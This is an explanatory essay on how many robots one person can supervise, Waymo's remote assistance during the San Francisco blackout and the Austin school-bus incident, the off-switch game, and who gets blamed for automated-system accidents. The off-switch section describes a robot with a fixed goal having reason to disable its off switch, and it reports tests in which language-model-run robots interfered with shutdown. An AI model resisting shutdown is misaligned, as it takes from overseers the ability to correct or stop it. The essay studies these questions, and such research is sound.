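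## How many robots one person can supervise

The delivery company has fifty robots and doesn't want to pay fifty people to look after them. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can handle at once. Fan-out depends mostly on how long a robot can work alone and how much of the supervisor's time it takes when it needs help.

### A simple formula

Suppose a delivery robot usually runs for nine minutes before it needs help, and the supervisor then spends one minute on it. She can help nine other robots while the first one runs, so she can handle ten. The usual formula is

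fan-out = (time a robot runs alone ÷ time one interaction takes) + 1

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested a similar formula. It has no "plus one" because they counted all the time a robot was active, including any time the user was still dealing with it. Groups of eight people raced to find ten targets in a simulated maze, with 18 robots each and cash prizes for the fastest. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving at any moment.

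| Type of robot | Fan-out, 35% of the maze blocked | Fan-out, 22% blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops at the first obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles and carries on | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a way round obstacles it can see | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The same person could therefore handle about six times as many robots if the robots were smarter and had fewer obstacles to avoid. Fan-out also depended on speed, falling from 2.5 to 0.9 when Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simplest robots. This means that people couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time. A company that makes its delivery robots faster may need more supervisors, even if the software is just as good.

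### Why the formula promises too much

A supervisor with ten of these delivery robots would be busy every minute of her shift. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time.

Two robots can also get stuck at the same time, and then one has to wait. If the ten robots need help at random moments and some problems take longer than others, standard queueing theory predicts that a robot will wait about two minutes on average for the supervisor. At any moment, two or three of the ten will be standing still.

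Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. With a two-minute wait, fan-out drops from ten to 9 ÷ (1 + 2) + 1, or four. Four is a bit too low, because with only four robots competing for the supervisor's attention, each would wait only about 20 seconds. The formula and the queue give consistent results at about six robots, which wait around 45 seconds each. A 45-second wait is harmless on a wide pavement but could be far too long on a level crossing, so whether six is acceptable depends on where the robots are waiting.

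Cummings and Mitchell measured how long vehicles wait by asking 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, to supervise four simulated military drones. A drone waited 35 seconds on average while its supervisor finished with another one, and about 82 seconds while the supervisor solved its problem. But when the supervisor hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention, the drone waited more than four minutes on average. In the busier sessions, these unnoticed problems accounted for 72% of all waiting time.

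Including the delays lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The drop was 36% with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the supervisor vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version pointed out upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. Still, the main finding fits the experiments on vigilance, since the supervisors mostly failed by not noticing.

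People also misjudge how long they can leave a robot alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), a conference paper, gives this as the reason the two most common formulas overestimate how many robots one person can supervise. In its account, the robot's ability sets an upper limit, and the number a person actually achieves falls further below that limit the more she misjudges what the robot can do. Olsen and Wood had seen something similar in their volunteers, who often redirected a robot before it got stuck, or gave it only short trips because they didn't trust it to manage longer ones.

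*Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often a person had to step in while a single robot practised tasks with objects such as a test tube and a brush. From this it estimated that one person supervising ten such robots would be busy between 8.5% and 31% of the time. The paper noted that these averages put no limit on how many robots might need help at once, so a long queue could still form.

### One command for a hundred robots

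A supervisor spends less time on each robot if she can command a whole group at once, rather than one robot at a time as assumed so far. If she takes a minute to send twenty robots to search a street, she spends three seconds per robot. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) reports that people in earlier work could command between eight and twelve robots at once, and explains that group commands can raise this number.

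The US defence research agency DARPA ran the largest test of one person supervising many robots, at Army training sites built to resemble towns. A "swarm commander" used a virtual-reality display to choose from prepared "plays", much as a quarterback does in American football, and adjusted them to the situation. The designers were aiming for 250 robots. They had 183 for the final exercise, 139 drones and 44 ground robots, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023).

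In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) used body sensors to track a commander's workload while more than a hundred robots were out at once. The workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions. In an Oregon State University interview, *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Julie Adams says the overload lasted three to five minutes at a time, typically in difficult conditions such as winds of 29 miles per hour. The result didn't surprise her, because the robots dealt with so many problems themselves. For example, when a drone's battery ran low, a replacement flew out automatically.

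This is good evidence that one person can direct a hundred robots, but not that she can watch each of them. The commander was also a trained member of the team that built the system. A few minutes of overload did little harm in an exercise where the robots could mostly operate without help, but even three minutes could lead to serious harm on a city street.

A sudden change in the number of robots seems to cause trouble of its own. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and people had to say what colour it was. Their accuracy hardly changed when the swarm grew or shrank by a few drones from one clip to the next. When it grew by eight or more, they did worse than people who had already been watching a swarm of that size. Hunt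 and colleagues point out that the task isn't realistic, because software could spot a missing drone. But a supervisor whose workload jumps without warning probably has similar trouble.

### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

Each Waymo taxi sends its own requests to the remote assistance agents, because Waymo doesn't run its taxis as a swarm. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 cars. By 30 November the fleet had grown to 4,488, the number of vehicles in two recalls described in Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). With 70 agents, that would be about 64 cars each, though Waymo may have hired more agents since February.

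Forty-three is far more than the handful of vehicles in most experiments, but Waymo's agents don't monitor the cars between requests. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) recommends a similar division of labour, in which a fleet manager watches for anything unusual and remote operators each help one vehicle at a time. It cites an argument that nobody can do both jobs at once, because understanding even one vehicle's situation takes too much attention.

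The following table is an illustration and does not describe Waymo's real workload. It assumes that each request takes an agent one minute, so 70 agents can answer 70 requests a minute, or one from each car every 43 minutes.

| Each car asks once every | Requests per minute | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 minutes | 50 | Agents are busy 71% of the time and rarely keep a car waiting |
| 43 minutes | 70 | Agents have no time to spare, and any bad luck creates a queue |
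| 10 minutes | 300 | The backlog grows by 230 requests a minute |

A large team handles problems that happen to coincide much better than one person does. If three cars in Phoenix get stuck in the same minute, three agents are probably free somewhere. A company can therefore safely plan for an average day with relatively few people, as long as the cars get stuck for unrelated reasons.

In the last row of the table, having a large team no longer helps. The backlog wouldn't keep growing at that rate, because waiting cars don't send new requests. It would level off with about 2,300 of the 3,000 cars waiting or getting help, and each car would drive for ten minutes and then stand still for 33.

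*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) does a similar calculation for the whole United States. It assumes that a vehicle needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours, a rate taken from Waymo's 2018 tests in California. At that rate, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all the driving in the country. But if an emergency produced 147,000 requests at once, there would be almost eight for every operator. Even if all the operators started work immediately, the last vehicles would wait about 35 minutes.

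### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and that they had worked well in smaller outages. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting at junctions for an answer made the traffic jams worse.

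The jams probably also made the queue of requests harder to clear. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who answers requests in the order they arrive may respond to a car that is still blocked by the one in front. Smith suspected that companies in general are bad at prioritizing requests when there are too many, and that they treat each car as independent when it is part of a larger system.

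Emergency services had to wait in a second queue, for Waymo's first-responder hotline. City dispatchers rang it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually got through by contacting the company's executives. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Someone had to go out and retrieve a car by hand more than 60 times, and first responders moved the car in at least two of those cases.

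SFCTA also says that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives the same number. Both seem to have mistaken stoppages for vehicles. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, quotes a city supervisor reading out Waymo data that list 1,593 stoppages. A company spokesperson told the site that just over 800 robotaxis entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so there were about two stoppages per car. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) adds that the data include only stops of at least two minutes.

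The correct figure is still bad. If those 800 cars had each requested one minute of help every ten minutes, they would have sent 80 requests a minute. That is more than 70 agents could have handled, even without the cars they also looked after in other cities.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't deal with so many cars that needed help at once, and he thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

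Waymo's managers told the city in March that they hadn't stopped immediately because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and because the utility had been too optimistic about when the power would return. These reasons are understandable, but they don't really answer Koopman, since Waymo could have stopped accepting new passengers while it finished the trips under way. His distinction between software and management is perhaps a little too neat, though. The rule that made cars ask for confirmation was part of the software, and nobody had checked whether it still made sense for a much larger fleet.

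### One cause, many cars

Waymo's agents had a suitable response to the blackout by the standard of Ashby's law, since "yes, go" would have been enough for many of the cars. But they didn't have time to give it hundreds of times. Waymo had sized its team for requests that arrive independently, and the blackout caused cars all over the city to send the same request.

Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product manager, told the city about the company's main fix, which is that it can now send a message about an outage to the whole fleet, so the cars don't need to contact an agent at dark traffic lights. Much as with the swarm commander, one person's decision then applies to hundreds of robots. The danger is that a mistaken message would also reach hundreds of robots, whereas an agent who gives bad advice normally misleads one car.

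The company also said it had trained its hotline staff better, started to sort problems by urgency and made it easier to bring in extra agents. It wouldn't say how many extra agents it had. The hotline matters because, from July 2026, a California law requires companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

The message about outages solves the problem of dark traffic lights, but the next problem that affects many cars at once may have a different cause. In July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of battery while idling in a holiday traffic jam in San Francisco and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A remote agent's advice can't move a car with a flat battery, so for this kind of failure the company needs tow trucks, or someone who calls the cars in before their batteries run down.

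Companies can prepare for many cars needing help at once without predicting each possible cause. They can rehearse what to do if half the cars in a city ask for help within ten minutes, and decide beforehand how long the queue may get before they stop taking passengers. They can also minimize the harm that waiting cars do. Smith argues that a car which pauses in a lane of traffic hasn't reached an adequate minimal risk condition. If every car in the queue had been parked at the kerb, a slow answer would have annoyed the passengers but not held up an ambulance.

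### How often do the cars ask?

The seven companies that replied to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey all refused to say how often remote workers step in. In January 2026, Waymo also refused to tell California's regulator how many of its cars had stalled during the blackout. It claimed the number was a trade secret, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

Waymo's published figures set an upper limit on how much help its cars get from remote agents. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and in February the fleet drove about four million miles a week. Even if the agents were always busy, they could have given at most one minute of help for every 5.7 miles. The true figure could be anywhere below that, so the cars might depend heavily on people, or they might need a minute of help only every 600 miles and hardly depend on them at all.

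With the real rate of requests and their usual length, anyone could work out how busy the agents are on a normal day and how large a surge they could handle. If they are busy 70% of the time, the fleet can't grow much before the company has to hire more agents, but if they are busy 5% of the time, 70 agents may be enough for anything short of a blackout. The rate would also show whether cars need less help as the software improves.

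To judge how a company would cope with another blackout, regulators would need not only an average but also figures for the busiest ten minutes of the year, the longest waits, and the number of requests that had the same cause. A low rate of requests isn't necessarily good, because a car that fails to detect its own mistake won't request help.

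## Who should have the final say, the supervisor or the robot

A driverless car that asks for help when it is unsure will sometimes get a wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, got one and drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

### A school bus in Austin

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a school bus stopped on a road with no central divider, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An oncoming Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop.

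Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went past, and the agent answered "No". The Waymo car drove on while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

The Waymo car at first did better than the five human drivers who passed the same bus, because it stopped. It was also in the best situation for remote assistance. The car was stationary, it was daylight, and the communication delay that makes remote braking so difficult hardly mattered. The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No".

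The agent may not have been the only problem, since the car in Austin might have passed the bus even if nobody had answered. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that Texas officials had already counted at least 19 illegal passes that school year. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its cars and said a software fault had contributed to their slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on.

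Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the investigation's final report to take 12 to 24 months. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a new investigation on 6 November 2026, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The new investigation covers 2,895 cars and will assess whether the recall fixed the fault. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the software.

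Waymo says it has had no school-bus tickets since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, but a car gets a ticket only if someone catches it. Koopman points out that most of the reports came from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras.

### What the software can refuse

In their replies to Senator Markey, Interiano of Aurora and five other companies wrote that their software can reject unsafe advice. Nuro wrote that its software overrides a remote worker's input if the input could create a risk. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi wouldn't act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". Waymo said that its cars can refuse unsafe paths and that it checks this ability in every software release. Tesla, the seventh company, described speed limits and connection checks instead.

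These assurances are believable for some mistakes. If a worker suggests a path through a parked van, the software can measure the distance to the van and reject the path, just as it enforces its other built-in limits. But the car in Austin sent the agent a question that its software apparently hadn't settled. To reject the agent's answer as false, the software would have needed good evidence of the correct answer. The software is therefore best at catching bad advice on questions where it needs little help.

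Waymo sent its letter five weeks after the Austin incident and two weeks before NTSB published its account. The senator had asked for details of every crash or near-miss involving remote assistance, and Waymo replied that such records were confidential. May Mobility also withheld its records, while Motional wrote that it had no such events. Nobody outside the companies can tell how often the software has received bad advice, or how often it has rejected that advice.

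### The off-switch game

The car in Austin followed an answer it should have ignored. AI safety researchers have mostly worried about the opposite, a robot that ignores a person it should obey. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the problem that a robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. It then examines what would give the robot a reason to leave the switch alone.

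In their game, a robot has a plan and three choices:

- It can carry out the plan at once, which bypasses the person.
- It can tell her the plan and wait while she allows it or switches the robot off.
- It can switch itself off.

The robot aims to do what is best for its supervisor, but it isn't sure whether its plan is good for her. She can't write down everything she wants, but she can recognise a bad plan when she sees one. She will let the robot go ahead if the plan is good and switch it off if the plan is bad, so a robot that cares only about her interests should be willing to wait for her decision.

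Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the supervisor always judges correctly, asking her about a plan is never worse for the robot than acting without asking or abandoning the plan. Asking is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the plan would turn out good or bad. The robot doesn't need to value obedience for its own sake, because the supervisor's decision gives it information it lacks.

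The robot gains from deferring to its supervisor only if she has a reason for her choice. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would gain nothing by waiting for her decision. A robot that is certain what she wants should defer only if she never makes a mistake. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child "a big red off switch".

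Engineers have to decide when a driverless car should ask a person and when it should act on its own, even though these cars don't try to disable their off switches. But researchers have reported tests in which robots run by language models interfered with attempts to switch them off.

### A gain of 10 or a loss of 20

Suppose a delivery robot plans to go round a van by using the road. The plan is worth 10 to the supervisor if it is good and −20 if it is bad. Switching the robot off is worth 0. The robot's software estimates a 70% chance that the plan is good.

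Suppose 70% of a robot's plans are good, with a value of 10 each, and 30% are bad, with a value of −20 each. If the robot acts without asking, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it first asks a supervisor who never errs, she allows the good plans and stops the bad ones, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7.

Now suppose she gives the wrong answer in a share *e* of cases, whether the plan is good or bad. The robot then loses some of the good plans and carries out some of the bad ones:

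value of asking = 7 × (1 − e) − 6 × e = 7 − 13e

This is more than 1 as long as *e* is below 6 ÷ 13, or about 46%, so even a supervisor who is only slightly better than a coin toss is worth asking.

If the plan is good 98% of the time, acting is worth 9.4 and asking the supervisor is worth 9.8 − 10.2*e*, where *e* is her error rate. Asking is then better only if she errs in fewer than about 4% of cases. Most of the plans she sees are good, so most of her mistakes stop the robot from doing something useful.

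The table adds two cases in which the robot would do better to stay put than to act without asking.

| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of asking someone who never errs | Asking is best if she errs in fewer than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | −17 | 1 | 5% of cases |
| 50% | −5 | 5 | 33% |
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 4% |

A fallible supervisor is most useful when the robot is unsure. When the evidence already points strongly one way, she has to be very accurate to improve on it. This counts equally against a rule that always gives the supervisor the final say and a rule that always gives it to the robot.

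### What the numbers assume

The most important assumption is that the robot's estimates are sound. Suppose its software puts the chance that a plan will turn out well at 98% when it is really 70%, and the supervisor is wrong 10% of the time. By its own figures, the robot should act without asking, but acting is really worth 1 and asking is worth 5.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one won't be much use. To make a robot safe, engineers therefore have to check, for example, that plans it rates at 70% turn out well about 70% of the time, rather than just make it doubt everything.

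The calculation also assumes that asking the supervisor has no downside. At 98%, even a perfect supervisor adds only 0.4, so asking is a mistake if the delay takes away more than that. Such delays caused serious problems in the San Francisco blackout.

A single error rate does not distinguish between wrongly stopping a robot and wrongly letting it proceed. A supervisor who clicks "yes" to everything never blocks a good plan, but she lets every bad one through. Asking her leads to the same actions as not asking her, but takes longer. If 98% of the robot's plans are good, she would still look accurate in a company's statistics, because she would be right 98% of the time.

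Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error by assuming that people err mainly when little is at stake. That seems too optimistic about remote supervisors, who get the cases the software couldn't handle. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this assumption and works out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The choice depends on only five statistics. A company would still have to measure how its own staff err before using the result.

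The original game also has only one decision, and the robot can learn what the supervisor wants only from her. If it had another way to learn this, it might have a reason to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. The game has only two players, the robot and the supervisor. The children getting on the bus in Austin were neither, so the game protects them only if the supervisor cares about them.

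### How much one answer should count

In the game, the person's decision is final once the robot has asked. A car can instead treat the person's answer as one more piece of evidence. How much weight it should give a "No" then depends on what its own sensors have detected.

Suppose a company's cars stop for a bus 1,000 times, and each time the software estimates a 90% chance that the signals are on. The agents answer correctly 95% of the time. The signals are on in 900 cases, and the agents wrongly answer "No" in 45 of them. The signals are off in the other 100 cases, and the agents correctly answer "No" in 95. So 45 of the 140 "No" answers are wrong, or almost a third.

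If the software had put the chance at 10%, only 5 of 860 "No" answers would be wrong. The agents are equally good in both cases, but a car could reasonably follow them only in the second. The NTSB hasn't published the Austin software's estimate, so nobody outside the investigation can say which case is closer to what happened.

Even 5 in 860 may be too many when the mistake could kill a child and the benefit is a minute saved. A sensible rule for school buses would let the car go only if both the software and the agent determine that the signals are off. The car would sometimes wait behind a bus with broken lights, but that is a small drawback.

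The same rule would work badly at a traffic light during a blackout, and worse on a level crossing. Who should have the final say therefore depends on whether staying or going is more dangerous, and engineers can settle much of this in advance for each kind of place.

Sometimes it is better to keep the question from arising. Koopman suggests that, until it had fixed the problem, Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars or used bus-tracking apps to keep them away from school buses. Shepardson reported that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and that Waymo refused. Stopping would have made the agent's answer unnecessary, but the company had the final say on that decision.

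### What crash rates can show

Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The figures are from the latest independent comparison, which covered about 50 million driverless miles and was done by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund. A difference this large may seem an obvious reason to let the car overrule the person.

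The difference varied a lot between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. Austin seems to have been an exception, judging by the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026).

Waymo's own comparison covers far more driving, about 271 million miles up to June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 instead of 58. It also calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off. These figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault, but the company chose the method and has an interest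 in the result. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

Together, the two comparisons are good evidence that a Waymo car with its remote agents is safer than an ordinary driver. But they measure the crash rate of the whole system, so they don't show how the agents affect it. The same rate could result whether the agents prevent many crashes, have little effect, or even cause a few.

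They do support leaving ordinary driving and emergency braking to the software. In January 2026, a nine-year-old girl ran out from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo says its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit her, and no remote worker could have done that.

A car's average performance is a poor guide to how well it judges the situations in which it asks for help, though. It may handle 99.9% of situations well and still do little better than chance in the few that make it stop and ask. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at obeying the law around school buses, despite their overall record. The car in Austin hit nobody, so crash rates don't include its mistake.

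Waymo could use its own records to find out how often its software and its agents err. It logs every interaction with an agent and measures how often agents are correct and how long they take. Reviewers could pick out the cases in which the software and the agent disagreed, and use the recordings to work out which was right. They could do this separately for school buses, blocked roads and hand signals from police. The calculation in the off-switch game requires these error rates, which a crash rate alone doesn't provide.

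### Is more control always better?

Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem*, argues that more control over robots is not always better, though most people who discuss the subject assume it is. He uses an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a passenger tells a driverless car on a motorway to stop. A car that obeyed every order directly would give the passenger more control but make them less safe, because it might stop in its lane and cause a pile-up.

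Nyholm is more interested in whether control can be bad in itself, which he thinks depends on who controls whom. People admire self-control, and many philosophers value it for its own sake. But most people think it is wrong for one adult to control another, even if nothing bad comes of it. If a robot is a tool through which its owner acts, keeping it under control is a bit like self-control. Nyholm suggests that a company or an army unit that controls its robots well shows a kind of virtue.

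A robot that looks and behaves like a human being is different. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have minds like ours, but he thinks such a robot can still represent a person. Someone who completely controls it then acts out something deeply wrong, even though the robot itself is not wronged. But giving up control could be dangerous. Nyholm advises people to avoid building humanlike robots without a very strong reason, or at least to control them in a way that acknowledges that controlling real people is wrong.

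One reply is that hardly anyone wants complete control. An owner who had to decide every movement of a robot's fingers might as well do the job herself. She needs only enough control to keep the robot safe and useful, and people often rightly have that much control over one another. A head chef can tell a cook to throw away a sauce, and a teacher can stop a pupil from leaving the classroom. Their authority is acceptable because it comes with a role and is limited to that role, so the chef has no say in whom the cook marries.

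This reply seems right, and it resolves most of the dilemma. Some uses of humanlike robots could still be harmful, because some people might enjoy humiliating one. But a nurse who orders a humanlike robot to set a patient down is exercising control that nurses should have.

Roles are also useful for robots that don't look like people. A passenger can choose a car's destination and ask it to pull over, but the car should pick a safe place to stop. A remote agent can tell the car that a street is closed. Neither needs the authority to send it past a school bus when its cameras show the stop arms are out.

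## Whom people and courts hold responsible

The delivery company, its engineers and the worker assigned to watch the robot all had some part in the accident outside the school. How much blame each deserves is debatable, but a prosecutor has to decide whom to charge, and a jury may have to divide the fault into percentages. If prosecutors and juries usually blame whoever was nearest the controls, having a human supervisor may do more to protect the company from blame than to protect the public from the robot.

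### The person nearest the controls

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operator of an automated system can take the blame for an accident they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. Newspapers blamed human error. But the operators had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and the tank they used as a guide stayed full. Managers had also tolerated a clogged pipe for weeks and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves.

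Her second example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly, and one of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer treated the sensor readings as invalid, which stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. One report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

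People sometimes blame the machine instead of its operator. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that investigators had months to find it before the story became public.

Elish studied press coverage and official reports, and says she is not writing about legal liability. She accepts that the Air France pilots had enough information to recover, so some of the blame they received was fair. Her complaint is that others escaped their share. A few famous accidents can't show how common this is. To find out, researchers need to keep the accident the same and change who was driving.

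### Sharing the blame with a car

In five experiments, Awad and Levine (2020) asked participants to read about a car that killed a pedestrian. In most versions, the car had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to correct the first, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants then rated the drivers from 0 to 100. When a driver was a machine, they rated the car or the company that made it.

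In some stories only the second driver made a mistake, by swerving into the pedestrian for no reason. Participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a person or a machine. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports average ratings in the first experiment of 81 to 87 for the driver who swerved and 16 to 22 for the other.

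In other stories, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. When a machine drove and a person supervised, the person received 73 points of blame and the machine 57. A machine driving under another machine's supervision received 68 for the same failure, so having a human supervisor reduced the machine's blame by about 11 points.

The size of the difference between people and machines varied a lot between experiments.

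| Experiment | Participants | What they read | Extra points for the person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 786 | A short story in which both drivers fail | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | The same | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A story in which swerving would have killed one person instead of five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | A realistic newspaper article in which both drivers fail | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | The same kind of article | 2.6 |

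Only the fifth experiment used a nationally representative sample of Americans, and it found the smallest difference, 2.6 points out of 100. Awad and Levine count this as a successful replication, and the result is statistically reliable. But such a small difference is a weak basis for their prediction that juries will tend not to hold carmakers responsible when both the driver and the car make mistakes.

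The second experiment also included a fully automated car. Participants readily blamed the car or its maker (76 points), and they also gave 33 points to the person inside, who had no part in the driving. These results are weak evidence against the responsibility gap, because the car in the story had plainly made an error. Awad and Levine didn't test an accident in which everyone had taken reasonable care.

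### Feeling responsible for a drone

Supervisors may judge their own responsibility differently from people who read about them. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. In each flight something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the supervisor had seven seconds to choose a response. The screen always showed six responses, but for some groups an AI system greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one available. No response could prevent a crash on the tenth flight, so every supervisor experienced at least one.

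People with only one response to choose felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had understood less and had done less to cause the crash. Whether the others had two, four or six responses made no significant difference. But the people with one response also made the best decisions on the first nine flights.

People given only one response could still refuse it, though people in all the groups hardly ever refused everything. This fits the claim by defenders of meaningful human control that pressing a button isn't enough to make someone responsible. On the last flight, however, people with six responses felt more responsible than people with one, even though they had no more power to prevent the crash. A company could exploit this by giving its supervisors choices that make no difference. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices".

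The single-response group felt less responsible, but it doesn't seem to have shifted that responsibility to the developer, whom all the groups rated about equally. Faas and colleagues write in their summary that ratings of the AI system's responsibility didn't change either, but they also report a significant difference between the groups with one and six responses. They didn't ask about the company that deployed the drone, though many philosophers would hold it responsible.

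People also blame robots they have met. *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?* (Kahn et al., 2012) describes a scavenger hunt in which researchers secretly controlled a robot called Robovie and had it wrongly tell 40 students that they hadn't won a $20 prize. About 65% of the students held Robovie at least partly accountable. They blamed it less than they would have blamed a person but more than they would have blamed a vending machine.

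Findings conflict on whether people blame robots or humans more for the same decision. Awad and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Malle and colleagues in which participants blamed a robot more than a human for letting a runaway train kill several miners instead of diverting it towards one. In Awad and Levine's third experiment, which posed a similar dilemma, participants blamed people slightly more than machines. Malle's robot acted alone, while Awad and Levine's machines shared the car with a person, which may explain the difference. However, the earlier version of Awad and Levine's paper reported no reliable difference in blame in the third experiment.

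Written stories also leave out most of what happens in a courtroom. Awad and Levine acknowledge that their participants knew nobody had died, and that real reports come with upsetting details and other people's opinions. A bigger limitation is that the stories specify what each driver did and should have done, which lawyers in a real case may spend years disputing.

### A death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The car was driving itself, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The most detailed account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

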